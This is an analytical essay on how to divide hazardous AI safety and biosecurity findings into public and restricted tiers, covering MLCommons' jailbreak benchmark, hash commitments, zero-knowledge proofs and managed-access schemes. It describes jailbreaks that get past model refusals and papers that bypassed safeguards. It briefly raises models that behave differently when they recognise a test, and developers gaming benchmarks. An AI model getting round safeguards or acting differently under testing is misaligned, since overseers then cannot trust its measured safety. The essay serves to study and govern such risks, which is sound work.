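
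### One claim through both schemes

Vishwarupe and colleagues work through an invented example in which a developer submits a paper concluding that its model gives no meaningful help with biological weapons. They divide this conclusion into separate claims. The central claim, that the model stayed below the company's threshold for "medium uplift" on 2,400 private questions about weapons of mass destruction, goes to controlled review. A second claim, that training raised the share of harmful requests the model refuses from 71% to 94%, relies on a public test, so anyone can check it. A third, that 90 days of monitoring revealed no growing problem, is restricted and can serve only as background.

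The imaginary panel accepts the central claim with three caveats. First, the AI system that scored the answers disagreed with human judges on about 8% of a sample, and the authors did not allow for this. At that rate, it would have got roughly 190 of the 2,400 answers wrong, enough to matter if the model finished close to the threshold. Second, the test did not let the model work as an agent. Third, nobody checked whether the model behaved differently because it recognised a test. The caveats narrow the claim from "no meaningful help" to "below this company's threshold, on these questions, without an agent's tools", which is much more useful to someone deciding whether to worry.

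The tier is less certain than the example implies. In the proposal's description of the restricted tier, live tests of whether a model helps with such weapons are the example of material that nobody can review, even confidentially. If the developer's evidence were a test of that kind, the paper could not include the claim that the model was below the threshold. Much therefore depends on whether some institution can safely handle the material, and the proposal gives no way to decide that.

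On Navaie's ladder, the standing committee would have to review the claim because the developer wants to use it to justify release. The committee might publish the method and scores, give the questions to vetted readers and agree to reconsider in a year. Navaie also expects an independent check of any claim this important. But he allows a "documented infohazard exception" to the full requirements, and a developer could take that as permission to skip the check, withhold the questions from everyone and still publish its conclusion. The NeurIPS rule would not allow this. The ladder would be safer if the exception applied only to what authors publish, not to the independent check.

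AI developers have drawn up their own tiers through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. Its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) sorts the contents of a biological safety test into public, trusted-network and private tiers. The Forum does not report whether its members follow this preliminary guidance. Some of the experts it consulted wanted more openness when a developer claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability, partly because there should be less to hide. If a model crosses a danger threshold, the guidance allows researchers to publish little more than the overall level of risk.

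Both parts of that advice are sensible, but following both lets readers guess a result from its tier. A developer that publishes full results for three models and only a summary for a fourth has shown attackers which model to try. Choosing the tier before running the test would prevent this, but it would also hide some harmless results.

### Gaming in both directions

An author can ask for too much secrecy, to protect a weak result or a trade secret, or for too little, to make a stronger claim or avoid the extra work. The NeurIPS proposal deals better with excessive secrecy, because authors who withhold material can claim less and the panel can overrule them. But the same rule gives authors a reason to publish material they should hold back, because the public tier supports the strongest conclusions. The heavier penalties all concern unjustified secrecy, and the panel would not normally see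 a paper whose authors had asked for the public tier. Ordinary reviewers would have to notice that a list of test questions is dangerous, possibly after the authors have already posted it online.

Navaie relies on random checks to deter laboratories from making hollow claims. Conferences and funders would check a random sample of papers, and independent teams would try to reproduce a set share of important safety claims, chosen by lottery. If the share were 10%, a laboratory that made one hollow claim would probably not be checked, but one that made twenty would have an 88% chance of facing at least one check. He argues that the lottery stops laboratories from labelling important claims as minor. But it draws only from claims already labelled as important, so someone would still have to check the labels.

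The simplest way to avoid either scheme is not to write up the finding. Participants in a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) supported tiered disclosure, but warned that unless companies have some protection from liability for what they disclose, they may have strong reasons to suppress information.

### Can a committee judge hazard?

The best evidence comes from biology and is discouraging. Greene, Alexanian and Palmer (2025), in *Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects*, asked 18 experienced reviewers and 49 students to assess four real projects from a student competition, using questions adapted from United States government guidance. Between 8 and 11 of the experienced reviewers assessed each project, and on two projects their ratings covered four points of a five-point scale. They disagreed with one another about as much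 as the students did.

The experts also chose among eight ways to manage each risk. Two experts assessing the same project agreed on about 60% of these options. Without the two most drastic, changing the project and stopping it, they agreed on 53%, compared with the 50% expected from coin tosses. The option closest to a release decision was a communication plan agreed in advance, which could mean leaving out details. Experts and students together endorsed it in 58 of 100 assessments.

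Two of the eight experts who assessed a project on spreading protective viruses to crops through insects would have stopped it. Greene and colleagues calculate that if a quarter of all experts share that view, a randomly chosen group of five has a 24% chance of including none of them. By the same calculation, the chance is 13% for a NeurIPS panel of seven and 42% for a ladder committee of three. If the lead researcher always supports the restriction, only two members of that committee can object, and the chance that neither shares the minority view rises to 56%.

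These results probably exaggerate the problem. The experts worked alone, could not question the project teams, and assessed projects chosen because they were neither clearly safe nor clearly dangerous. Discussion should bring people closer to agreement, though a group that starts out agreeing may only become more certain. Better forms may not help much either, and a five-part form like Navaie's may improve the record of a judgement more than the judgement itself. The students rated each project before and after working through the questions, and on average their ratings did not change.

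Raters in other fields also give inconsistent scores. Software companies commonly rank security flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2023), 59 CVSS users scored the same flaws twice, and 68% of the users gave different severity ratings the second time. *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities* (2026) gives one reason why scores conflict. Some flaws allow both an easy attack and a difficult one, and organisations differ on which to score, so two conflicting scores can both be right. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three experts rated the safety of AI answers about mental health and disagreed most where the stakes were highest.

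In *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), eight people assessed threats to a payment system for AI agents without having to rate severity themselves. After two practice examples, they answered 21 narrow questions about each threat, and a formula converted their answers into a severity band. The result matched the reference band in 111 of 120 ratings. The subject was narrow and the figure isn't adjusted for chance agreement, but the method is worth copying. A release committee could ask whether the material names a specific technique, whether a fix exists and whether the affected model is already available to download, before anyone says how dangerous the finding is.

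Somebody must still decide how much danger is too much, and people with the same facts will disagree. Greene and colleagues suggest that members write down their views before discussing them, and that forms include a question about exactly how the harm would happen. Both steps take little effort and would give an appeal committee something to examine besides a verdict.

### What authors do without a tier rule

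Authors who have no such rule often do no more than mention the danger. In *Recognition Without Mitigation*, Happe and Cito (2026) examined 54 papers from 2023 to 2026 that introduced AI agents able to carry out cyberattacks. They found 35 by searching a publication database and another 19 by following citations of two early papers. One of them scored each paper on eleven points, two language models scored the papers again, and Happe and Cito settled the differences together.

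Of the 54 papers, 31 (57%) recognised that someone could misuse the work, but only 8 (15%) reported a concrete countermeasure, such as telling a company about a flaw, limiting access to the agent for security reasons, or giving defenders advice specific to attacks by language models. Including general advice, such as hardening a computer system, brings the total to 17. Nearly half of the papers that recognised the danger reported no countermeasure of any kind.

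Of the papers, 91% described precautions that protected the experiment itself, such as running the agent in an isolated environment. Nine papers reported getting around a model's safeguards, and none mentioned telling the model's developer. The code for 21 papers was released, and another six papers printed the attack prompts. Only four papers reported withholding or limiting access for security reasons.

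The study measures only what authors wrote in their papers. Another 23 papers have no statement on whether the code is available, and some of those authors may have withheld it deliberately. By counting general advice and every unexplained absence of code as countermeasures, Happe and Cito get an upper limit of 70% of papers with at least one. The true figure is probably well below that, since an author who withheld code for safety would have little reason not to say so.

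Most of these papers predate the current rules at six leading security conferences, all of which can reject a paper for handling ethics poorly. USENIX Security requires the most of authors, who must describe how they have reduced the risks or list those that remain. EuroS&P and AsiaCCS give authors only a sentence or two of guidance.

AI conferences also have rules in use, but these are disclosure requirements and don't assign findings to tiers. ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025) announced that a major language-technology conference would publish authors' answers to its responsibility checklist with their papers. The checklist mentions limited release of models, and defences published alongside attacks, as possible ways to reduce risk. NeurIPS (2026) requires authors who submit datasets to its evaluations track to document limitations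 and intended uses in a standard format.

Happe and Cito expect the gap to remain under the new security rules, because authors can satisfy most of the rules by describing the risk. They want conferences to ask authors directly how they will release their work and what defenders should do about it. A tier request would require authors to answer the release question, because they cannot fill one in without deciding what to withhold.

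## How one finding is divided into a public and a restricted part

An author who withholds some of a finding has to choose which parts to withhold. The parts of a typical AI test differ in how much they help other researchers and how much they help an attacker.

| Part | What other researchers can do with it | What an attacker can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusion | Prepare for the problem or dispute the claim | That something is possible |
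| Scores | Compare systems and see how large an effect is | Which system is weakest, if the scores are detailed enough |
| Method | Judge whether the test measures the right thing | Roughly how to look for the same weakness |
| Test questions and data | Rerun the test and find bad questions | Which pieces of dangerous knowledge matter |
| Prompts and answers | Check individual results | A working attack, or the dangerous answer itself |
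| Code | Repeat the whole experiment cheaply | A tool that takes little skill to use |

Danger and scientific value both usually increase towards the bottom of the table, so an author can rarely remove the danger without losing some of the value. The order has exceptions. Code that only calculates averages is harmless, and a conclusion that is an idea hazard can be the most dangerous part.

### What MLCommons published and withheld

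MLCommons, a group of companies and universities that builds shared tests for AI, had to make these choices for a test of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's refusals. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) gave eight freely downloadable models 264 harmful requests, 24 for each of 11 kinds of harm. They used the requests first in plain form and then rewritten with known jailbreaks. The share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% for the plain requests to 18.65% for the rewritten ones, an average "resilience gap" of 7.57 percentage points.

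| Material | Published | Available only to authorised reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | A classification of jailbreak types, and how well each broad category worked across all the models | The particular jailbreaks, the rewritten prompts, the settings and the code |
| Scores | Each model's overall grade and resilience gap, and results for each kind of harm pooled across models | Each model's results for each kind of harm and each jailbreak category |
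| Automatic grader | Its stages, scoring rules and measured error rates | The models inside it, their instructions, and the thresholds for calling an answer unsafe |
| Records | Summary figures | Every prompt, answer, human rating and score |

The reviewers are auditors and trusted researchers who work under controlled conditions. So far, one member organisation has reviewed how MLCommons implemented the jailbreaks.

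None of the jailbreaks is new. The team took them all from published research, practitioners' reports and community submissions, so a patient attacker could find many of them. MLCommons is mainly withholding a shortlist of the ones that still work, with the settings that made them most effective. In Bostrom's terms, this is an attention hazard. MLCommons also keeps the prompts secret to stop developers from training their models to refuse those particular prompts, which could raise their grades without making the models any safer.

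The scores form a table with a row for each of the eight models and a column for each of the 11 kinds of harm. MLCommons publishes an overall result for each model and each kind of harm, but none of the 88 individual cells. A company choosing a model can see which one resists jailbreaks best, and a lawmaker can see which harms need attention, but someone who wants help with a weapon doesn't learn which model is most likely to give it. Withholding the cells matters more than usual here because people can download all eight models, and nobody can fix the copies they already have.

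Maple and colleagues treated every decision to publish as irreversible, and judged each item by its worst realistic harm, not its typical harm. They asked how severe and widespread the harm could be, whether the content had any lawful use, and whether attackers are held back mainly by a lack of information or a lack of materials. For weapons that kill indiscriminately, they expect never to publish anything more detailed than results pooled across models. Material on child sexual exploitation has no lawful use, but child-safety experts said results for each model would help the organisations that respond to such abuse. MLCommons therefore expects to publish those results in future.

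It has not done so yet because MLCommons accepted a member organisation's proposal that results this sensitive should come with margins of error. The automatic grader still makes too many mistakes for that, and 24 requests per kind of harm is a small sample. If a model gave unsafe answers to a fifth of 24 unrelated requests, the usual 95% margin would be about 16 percentage points either way. The restricted part therefore includes some results that are too unreliable to publish and some that are too dangerous.

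### What a reader can check

Maple and colleagues disclose that one of the models they tested had also helped to write the prompts for one jailbreak, which may have made that model's score look worse than it should. Readers can calculate the largest effect this could have had. The jailbreak supplied about one in 11 of the model's answers under attack. In the worst case, where all of those answers were unsafe, leaving them out would lower the model's unsafe rate under attack, *R*, by (1 − *R*)/10. For a model with an unsafe rate of 40%, the correction could be no larger than six percentage points.

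Other results are hard to interpret without the models' answers. Three of the five larger models gave fewer unsafe answers to the jailbreaks than to the plain requests. These models may be very robust, but they may also have misunderstood the rewritten requests or refused anything that looked like a jailbreak, regardless of what it asked for. The grader may also have made mistakes. An auditor who read the answers could probably tell which explanation was right, but ordinary readers don't have access to them.

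Readers also cannot tell whether MLCommons implemented the jailbreaks well. The team sometimes failed to reproduce the success rates in the original papers, perhaps because newer models are harder to jailbreak or because earlier researchers used looser criteria for success. A badly implemented jailbreak would also lower the success rates, making every model look safer than it is.

### What the public part should contain

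The most detailed guidance on this comes from McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for the reports that developers publish about their models. It covers tests of chemical and biological knowledge and has 28 criteria in six groups:

- **Threat:** what danger the test is about, what score would show that the model has or lacks the dangerous ability, and an example question with an answer.
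- **Construction and grading:** how many questions there are, who or what graded the answers, and how often graders agreed.
- **Prompting:** which version of the model the developer tested, how it tried to get the model's best performance, and which safeguards were on.
- **Performance:** the scores, their uncertainty and the number of runs.
- **Comparison:** how well people did on the same test, or why a human comparison would not be useful.
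- **Interpretation:** what the developer concluded, what evidence would change its mind, how long it had to study the results before release, and whether anyone disagreed.

A report gets full, half or no credit for each criterion.

Very little of this would help someone make a weapon, and a developer can black out the dangerous parts of even the example question. In one invented example, McCaslin and colleagues hide the pathogen, the gene and the laboratory steps, but leave enough for a reader to see that the answer must be a detailed protocol. They add that the question is in the 54th percentile for difficulty, which shows that its difficulty is typical. In another invented example, the developer registers in advance that a score below 60% would be strong evidence that the model lacks expert laboratory skills. This reveals nothing dangerous and stops the developer from moving the threshold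 after seeing the score.

McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts and changed or removed criteria that reviewers thought too sensitive. A developer that leaves out the number of questions or the graders' rate of agreement will therefore find it hard to justify the omission on security grounds. A developer can omit a sensitive detail without losing credit if it shows the detail to an independent body and includes that body's statement in the report.

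STREAM measures only how well a developer describes a test, so a bad test can get full marks if it is described thoroughly. Under STREAM, a developer should also name the model that graded the answers, but MLCommons keeps its grader secret so that developers can't train their models to score well with it. The exception for sensitive details could resolve this conflict if an independent body examined the grader and reported on it. A review of the jailbreaks by one of MLCommons' own members provides weaker assurance.

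### Proving that a result exists

Researchers who withhold a result may later want to prove that they had it on a certain date. Arbesman's *Timestamping Science and Magical Text* describes how scientists once did this with anagrams. Newton recorded part of his work on calculus by counting the letters in a Latin sentence and including the counts in his correspondence. Galileo scrambled a sentence about the shape of Saturn. Kepler tried to unscramble it and got a different sentence, which said that Mars has two moons. Galileo's anagram therefore fitted at least two messages, but a useful commitment has to hide the message and fit only one.

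The modern method is a hash commitment, which uses the kind of fingerprint that the Partnership on AI suggested for withheld work. The fingerprint is a short string that a hash function calculates from the file. The same file always gives the same string, but changing one comma gives a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same string or to recover the file from its string. The researcher publishes the string now and the file later, and anyone can then check that they match.

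But a short message can be guessed even if the hash function cannot be reversed. On 29 November 2026, someone with advance knowledge of Anthropic's research on lattice cryptography posted the hash of a paper's title. The Block's *Cryptographer says forthcoming Anthropic result does not appear to affect Bitcoin* (2026) identifies this person as the cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi, while the newsletter thezvi names Charles Hoskinson, the founder of the cryptocurrency Cardano. By the next morning, the security researcher Michael Debono had proposed a title with the same hash, and The Block confirmed the match by repeating the calculation. Debono had used AI models to guess the title, according to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whose account appears in the Turkish news report *Anthropic makalesi kripto dünyasını ikiye böldü*.

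The guess did little damage, because Anthropic published the papers about 11 hours later. But if months had remained in the embargo, the title would have shown specialists what kind of algorithm to look for and which mathematical problems it solved.

Random padding prevents people from recovering a title from its hash by guessing. If someone who knows the subject can reduce a title to ten slots, with 20 plausible phrases for each, there are about ten trillion possible titles, and a computer that tests a billion a second will finish in under three hours. If the author adds 128 random bits to the title before calculating the hash, and keeps them secret until publication, each possible title has about 3 × 10³⁸ versions. At the same speed, testing every version of a single title would take about 10²² years.

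Padding matters most for short statements, because nobody is likely to guess every word of a long paper. If a developer commits to a test score between 0.0% and 100.0%, there are only 1,001 possibilities, and a laptop can try them all instantly.

A published hash shows that someone had a particular text by a particular date, but not that the text is true or that this person wrote it. The person who posted the hash in November, for example, had only seen Anthropic's work, not done it. A developer could also post hashes of two opposite conclusions, "dangerous" and "not dangerous", on the same day and later reveal only the more convenient one.

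### Proving that a secret result is correct

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a statement about a secret is true without revealing the secret. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) illustrates this with a program that adds two private numbers. The proof shows that the program ran correctly and produced 5, but nobody who checks it can tell whether the numbers were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4.

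Google's quantum-computing laboratory used such a proof in March 2026. Many cryptocurrencies rely on elliptic-curve cryptography, which a large enough quantum computer could break. In *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) found that the attack would need fewer than half a million physical qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, nearly 20 times fewer than earlier estimates. They published this estimate but withheld the circuits, the exact sequences of operations. They reasoned that only an attacker needs the circuits, while defenders need the estimate because they may delay replacing their cryptography if they think an attack is further off than it is.

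The proof works in four steps:

1. Google writes a public program that checks a circuit for the most expensive part of the attack, and publishes a hash that commits it to one secret circuit.
2. The program generates about 9,000 random test inputs from the circuit itself. Google can't choose easy inputs, because any change to the circuit changes them all.
3. The program simulates the circuit on every input, and stops if an answer is wrong or the circuit is larger than Google says.
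4. Special software produces a proof that the program reached the end, which anyone can verify without seeing the circuit.

A circuit that failed on one input in 1,000 would have only about a 0.01% chance of passing 9,000 random tests. Occasional failures don't matter anyway, because the attack works if the circuit is right on most inputs. The estimate of half a million qubits also depends on assumptions about future hardware, which the proof does not cover and readers have to judge as they would in any other paper.

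They also have to trust the checking program. In April, the security company Trail of Bits produced a false proof that Google's checking program accepted. The proof's circuit appeared to use fewer qubits than either of Google's and none of the most resource-intensive operations, called Toffoli gates. One bug had let the company hide these operations from the program's count, and another had let it erase information in a way that a quantum computer can't. Google fixed the bugs, which didn't affect its scientific claims. Trail of Bits found them because Google had published the program, which is a good reason to put the checking program in the public part.

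The method suits findings that a program can check. It would be much harder to apply to a claim that a model gives dangerous advice about viruses, because someone has to judge whether the advice is dangerous. A proof could show that an automatic grader gave the answers a certain score, but if the grader made as many mistakes as MLCommons' does, the proven score would include those mistakes.

### How outsiders rebuild the restricted part

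On 1 June, about two months after Google withheld its circuits, Schrottenloher (2026) published complete circuits in *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms*. They needed about 1.5% more qubits than Google's but 6.5–10% fewer Toffoli gates.

He had several clues. Babbush and colleagues had acknowledged that the proof revealed two facts about their design, which they considered unsurprising, and their paper described the overall structure of the attack. The step that required the most resources was known to be a kind of multiplication. Four months before the proof, members of the same team had published a paper about a different algorithm that included a way to do that multiplication in less space. Gidney (2026), who co-wrote the Google paper, writes in *The French have the Quantum Circuits* that the team knew anyone could combine the two papers and did not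 expect the design to stay secret through the year.

Earlier publications and published scores matter as much as the details in the new paper when an author checks for dangerous information. A rival can use the scores to judge what is achievable and when to keep trying.

The announcement also attracted competitors. Gidney describes a public contest on the same problem as a direct consequence of Google's paper. *ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) reports on an open contest in which more than 100 people and their AI agents tried to reduce the number of qubits multiplied by the number of Toffoli gates. By 26 July they had cut this product from 10.75 billion to 1.496 billion, half of Google's 2.993 billion. The comparison is only approximate because the contest set a slightly easier task, but a version adapted to the full attack also used fewer qubits and Toffoli gates than Google's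 circuits. It is hard to say how much of this improvement the proof caused, since by then the contestants could also read Schrottenloher's design.

Gidney now thinks his team should simply have published the circuits. He argues that a proof attracts attention and reveals to other researchers that a solution exists. It also reveals to criminals and governments whom to threaten for the secret.

He is probably right about this case. Nobody had a quantum computer that could run the attack, so the secret would have mattered much only if it lasted for years. Defenders would also have learned what resources the attack needs just as quickly from an open paper. Two months would be much more useful for a software flaw, but a proof that names the software could start the race that Gans describes. A padded hash with no description gives attackers nothing to look for, but it also gives nobody a reason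 to believe the result until the author reveals it.

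## How restricted readers are chosen and bound

When an author withholds material from the public version, somebody has to choose who may see that material and what they must promise. Scientists have long done this with people's genetic records, and the newer schemes for AI borrow much of the procedure.

### From application to withdrawal

People who want access usually start by giving their name, employer and purpose. For example, scientists who want to use restricted keywords or sequences on the AI platform of Biohub, a research organisation, fill in its *Request for Research Access*, and a review can take up to 30 days. That wait is tolerable for a model that will be available for years, but it would use up a sixth of a six-month embargo.

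Reviewers then check who the applicant is and why they need the material. At FaceBase, a repository of research data, a committee approves each user for a fixed period and a stated purpose. An official authorized to bind the applicant's institution also takes part, so the institution and the scientist are both responsible for a breach. The approval also covers staff and trainees under the lead scientist's direct supervision.

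The next step is the agreement. Stony Brook University's *NIH Controlled-Access Data* lists typical terms for restricted data from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. These terms limit who may have the data and where users may store it, and can require users to report unauthorised access and to return or destroy the data.

The author can send readers a copy of the material, or require them to read it on a controlled computer or inside the company, as "embedded assessors" do at some AI developers. Whoever runs a controlled computer can log what each reader opens and close the account if something looks wrong. An author who has sent a copy can only ask the reader to delete it and trust that they did. These controls protect a large dataset much better than a finding that fits in a sentence, because a reader who loses access can still remember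 the finding.

### How far a reader may pass it on

Some warnings are too urgent to wait for a negotiated agreement, so security teams often use the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) instead. Its labels show how widely a recipient may share information. According to SecurityWeek, a British government body created the protocol in 1999. FIRST, an international association of security teams, launched the current version in August 2022. FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)* defines four labels, one of which has a stricter variant.

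| Label | Whom a recipient may tell |
|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Nobody else. In a meeting, the information stays with the people present |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's own organisation who need to know |
| TLP:AMBER | The same people, and clients who need to know |
| TLP:GREEN | Others in the same community, but not through public channels |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone |

The sender can add restrictions, and a recipient who wants to share more widely needs the sender's explicit permission.

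Suppose a developer finds a prompt that gets past the safeguards of a chatbot used in hospitals. If it sends the prompt to a security company under TLP:RED, the person who receives it can't share it with the colleagues who would have to write a fix. TLP:AMBER lets the company share it with those colleagues and the hospitals it serves, but the developer then no longer knows how many people have the prompt.

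The labels work only if recipients act in good faith. FIRST does not treat TLP as a formal classification scheme, and the labels don't cover encryption or licensing. They are also not meant to affect freedom-of-information laws, so a public agency may have to release a document marked TLP:RED. If the sender of a TLP:GREEN message doesn't define the community, recipients should assume it means people who work in cybersecurity and defence, so a biologist's warning about a virus could go to network engineers instead of virologists.

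### Microsoft's protein-design data

The most complete scheme in use for restricting access to an AI finding is probably the one Microsoft set up in 2025 for its protein design research. Companies that make DNA to order use software to screen orders for anything dangerous. In a project that began in late 2023, Microsoft's researchers found that AI tools could redesign dangerous proteins, such as the poison ricin, so that this software missed them. They spent ten months working confidentially with DNA companies and others on methods and patches. They published in *Science* in October 2025, after the patches were in wide use.

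The team still had to decide what to do with the data and code, which could help someone look for the remaining gaps. According to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, they consulted government agencies, biosecurity organisations and policy experts. Some wanted everything published so that the work could be reproduced, while others wanted restraint.

The team gave the material to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit. Researchers apply to IBBIS by stating their identity, affiliation and intended use, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request. The material comes in several tiers, from low-risk summaries through sensitive technical data to the most critical software. Approved readers sign an agreement written for their case, in which they promise not to disclose what they receive.

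Microsoft also gave IBBIS an endowment to run the scheme permanently, and arranged for another trusted organisation to take over if IBBIS can't continue. IBBIS can lift the restrictions when the risks subside, though Microsoft gives no date or test for deciding that they have. Without arrangements like these, a restricted dataset can easily become permanently unavailable by accident when the grant that pays someone to answer requests runs out.

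In July 2026, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the patched software could recognise redesigned proteins ordered in small pieces. IBBIS also holds this study's restricted data, and one of the study's authors works there. A scientist who wants to challenge the study must therefore apply to an organisation with a stake in it. A published rule barring authors and their close colleagues from decisions about access would be an easy precaution.

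### Stricter checks for riskier tools

IBBIS looks after a few studies, but biologists build new AI tools all the time. Most are harmless, so a scheme that covers them all has to leave most of them unrestricted. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) proposes one for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American nonprofit organisation. It sorts tools into four levels of risk and sets separate rules for downloading a tool and for using it on its developer's servers.

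| Risk level | Example | Who may download the whole model | Who may use it on the developer's servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether two proteins will interact | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | A general model of proteins or genomes that nobody has tested in a laboratory | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Designs versions of a common gene-therapy virus that evade existing immunity | The same, with a reason to use the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users |
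| 4, high | Trained on genomes of high-risk pathogens, with new laboratory data on what different variants do | The same, with a specific project that requires it | The same, with a reason to use the tool |

Above level 1, a hosted tool requires only the check used for a download one level lower, because its developer can keep the safeguards in place and notice things like a sudden surge in requests.

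For a downloaded level 2 tool, a developer would confirm the user's email address or phone number and look for a connection to a relevant institution or group. For level 3, it would also check a government ID or hold a video call, and look for signs that the person belongs to the scientific community, such as publications or conference talks. For level 4, it would examine the project by reading the grant documents or calling someone else at the institution who knows the plans. Users could share a level 2 tool only with other legitimate users, and could not share level 3 or 4 tools.

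Developers with no biosecurity experts to help them would set the level themselves. Carter and Butchello give them a list of ways each kind of tool could be misused, and three warning signs: new experimental data, designs unlike anything in nature, and the ability to work across many organisms. The gene-therapy tool in the table stays at level 3 partly because it probably wouldn't work on other viruses. Two developers with similar tools may well choose different levels, given how much experienced reviewers disagreed about the same four student biology projects.

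Academics may also have little reason to take part. In *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), a University of Virginia academic who sits on promotion committees objects that these committees took years to start rewarding open code and freely downloadable models, and that most would not count a restricted release as an achievement. The laboratory would also have to pay to host the tool for years. Carter and Butchello want funders to provide cheap or free hosting, which would address the cost but not the lack of credit towards promotion.

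A reader who receives a written finding has all of it, like a user who downloads a model. But an author can sometimes answer questions about a dataset without handing it over, which is closer to offering a hosted tool.

### Five levels for pathogen data

*Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science*, proposes roughly this plan for restricting some of the data that biological models learn from. A companion paper by an overlapping group, *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026), details the five "Biosecurity Data Levels" (BDLs).

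| Level | What an AI model could learn from the data | Access | Examples of added security |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not listed below, which covers the vast majority of biological data | Open | Optional monitoring |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and fungi | Managed | Access logs, download limits, alerts for unusual behaviour |
| BDL-2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics jump between species, survive outdoors or escape detection | Only for accredited people | Physical security keys, watermarks |
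| BDL-3 | How viruses that infect humans spread, cause disease, or resist immunity and treatment | Approval for each use | A secure research environment, decoy data |
| BDL-4 | What makes a potential pandemic virus spread better, cause worse disease or evade immunity better than natural strains | Screening in advance | The same, with facial recognition and records of where data came from |

The case for controlling data rests partly on Evo 2, a model trained on genomes. Its developers left out viruses that infect animals, plants and fungi, and the model did poorly on viruses that infect humans. When other researchers trained it further on sequences from such viruses, it became better at predicting sequences it hadn't seen and at recognising variants of the COVID-19 virus that escape immunity. Anyone who has downloaded the model can do the same, so leaving dangerous data out of training achieves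 little if the data are easy to get online.

Bloomfield and colleagues admit that the levels depend on the untested assumption that measurements of what a virus does will be more dangerous than its genetic sequence. Several models already use sequences alone to predict how well a virus will fare. If such models keep improving, the sequence data at BDL-1 would need stricter controls than the proposal gives them.

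In a secure research environment, scientists send their code to the data, and a checker reviews the results before the scientists receive them. English researchers already study patients' health records this way through a system called OpenSAFELY. For dangerous biological data, the checker would also look for hazardous sequences or laboratory instructions, and scientists couldn't take away a model trained on the most dangerous material. Training a large model there would need far more computing power than health research usually does.

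Other controls aim to catch or slow a leaker. A watermark is a hidden mark in the data that helps trace a leaked copy to its source. Watermarks are hard to preserve when someone edits the data, and a thief might plant one to incriminate somebody else. A decoy is a fake record that no honest project should need, so opening it raises an alarm. A download limit makes it slow to steal everything, and an automatic monitor might flag someone who copies a lot of data in the week before leaving a job.

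The restrictions would cover only newly created data. An independent Pathogen Data Board would write the rules, which would bind private companies as well as scientists with government grants. The board would promise decisions by a deadline and allow appeals to a neutral body. Bloomfield and colleagues proposed the deadline and appeals because of problems at the NIH, whose committees can take months to decide on requests for genetic data. Scientists have complained that some of those decisions seem arbitrary, and appealing them is difficult or impossible.

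The restrictions would end for any pathogen causing a significant outbreak, so that scientists everywhere could work on it. This exception is necessary, but data on how the virus spreads are most useful during an outbreak to vaccine makers and perhaps also to someone who wants to make the outbreak worse. The data would also stay public after the outbreak ends. The board would have to decide in advance which data to release, because it would have no time to debate each dataset.

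### Giving defenders the tool first

Differential access, a scheme from 2025, starts from the people a developer wants to help. It concerns AI tools for cybersecurity, where refusing everyone leaves defenders worse off if attackers get similar tools elsewhere. The developer can "promote access" to low-risk abilities through open release or subsidies, "manage access" to riskier ones by checking users and limiting what each can do, or "deny by default" and admit only a select few. Even under the strictest approach, the developer should look for some way to benefit defenders.

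Who gets access depends on how dangerous the tool is, how safely a defender could handle it, and how many people depend on that defender. The last two can conflict. Patients depend on a small hospital, for example, but it may have nobody who could keep a powerful hacking tool secure. The tool's owner could instead give it to a security company that serves many hospitals, or attack the hospital's systems with permission and report what it finds to the hospital.

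An author can treat a finding in the same way. If a prompt defeats chatbots' safeguards, the author can offer to test it on each of a hundred companies' chatbots and tell each company whether it worked, instead of sending them all the prompt. This takes more effort than sending an email, and a company whose chatbot fails the test still needs some detail to repair the fault, but most companies would find out that they had nothing to repair.

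Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave large American companies early access to Claude Mythos Preview, fits the "manage access" approach. Many people use those companies' software, so they benefit from the patches without access to the model. But Anthropic chose the companies, and companies elsewhere had no say. Who should make such choices is becoming a general question, because leading developers increasingly restrict their most capable models. CSET's *'Too Dangerous to Release' Is Becoming AI's New Normal* (2026), a notice from a Georgetown University research centre about a *TIME* article, gives GPT-Rosalind as another example and raises the question of who should govern access.

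### What governments could tell each other

Governments could act as gatekeepers instead of companies, and several have institutes that test AI models. In *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, Thurnherr (2025) considers what the British and American AI safety institutes, as both were then called, should tell an international network of such institutes. These two had the most to share because leading AI companies were based in their countries and gave them information.

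Her test has two questions. Could the information include a company's private property? Could it advance AI capabilities or endanger national security if it leaked? If both answers are no, the institute shares the information by default. If either is yes, the institute withholds it from the network, though it might tell a trusted ally. If the answers are unclear, it decides case by case.

The institutes would freely share standards for testing and risk management, definitions of an AI incident, and the software they use to run tests. They would decide case by case whether to share detailed test methods, forecasts, early research, and the results of tests on models already on sale. They would normally withhold unreleased models, pre-release test results, and reports of cyberattacks on AI companies.

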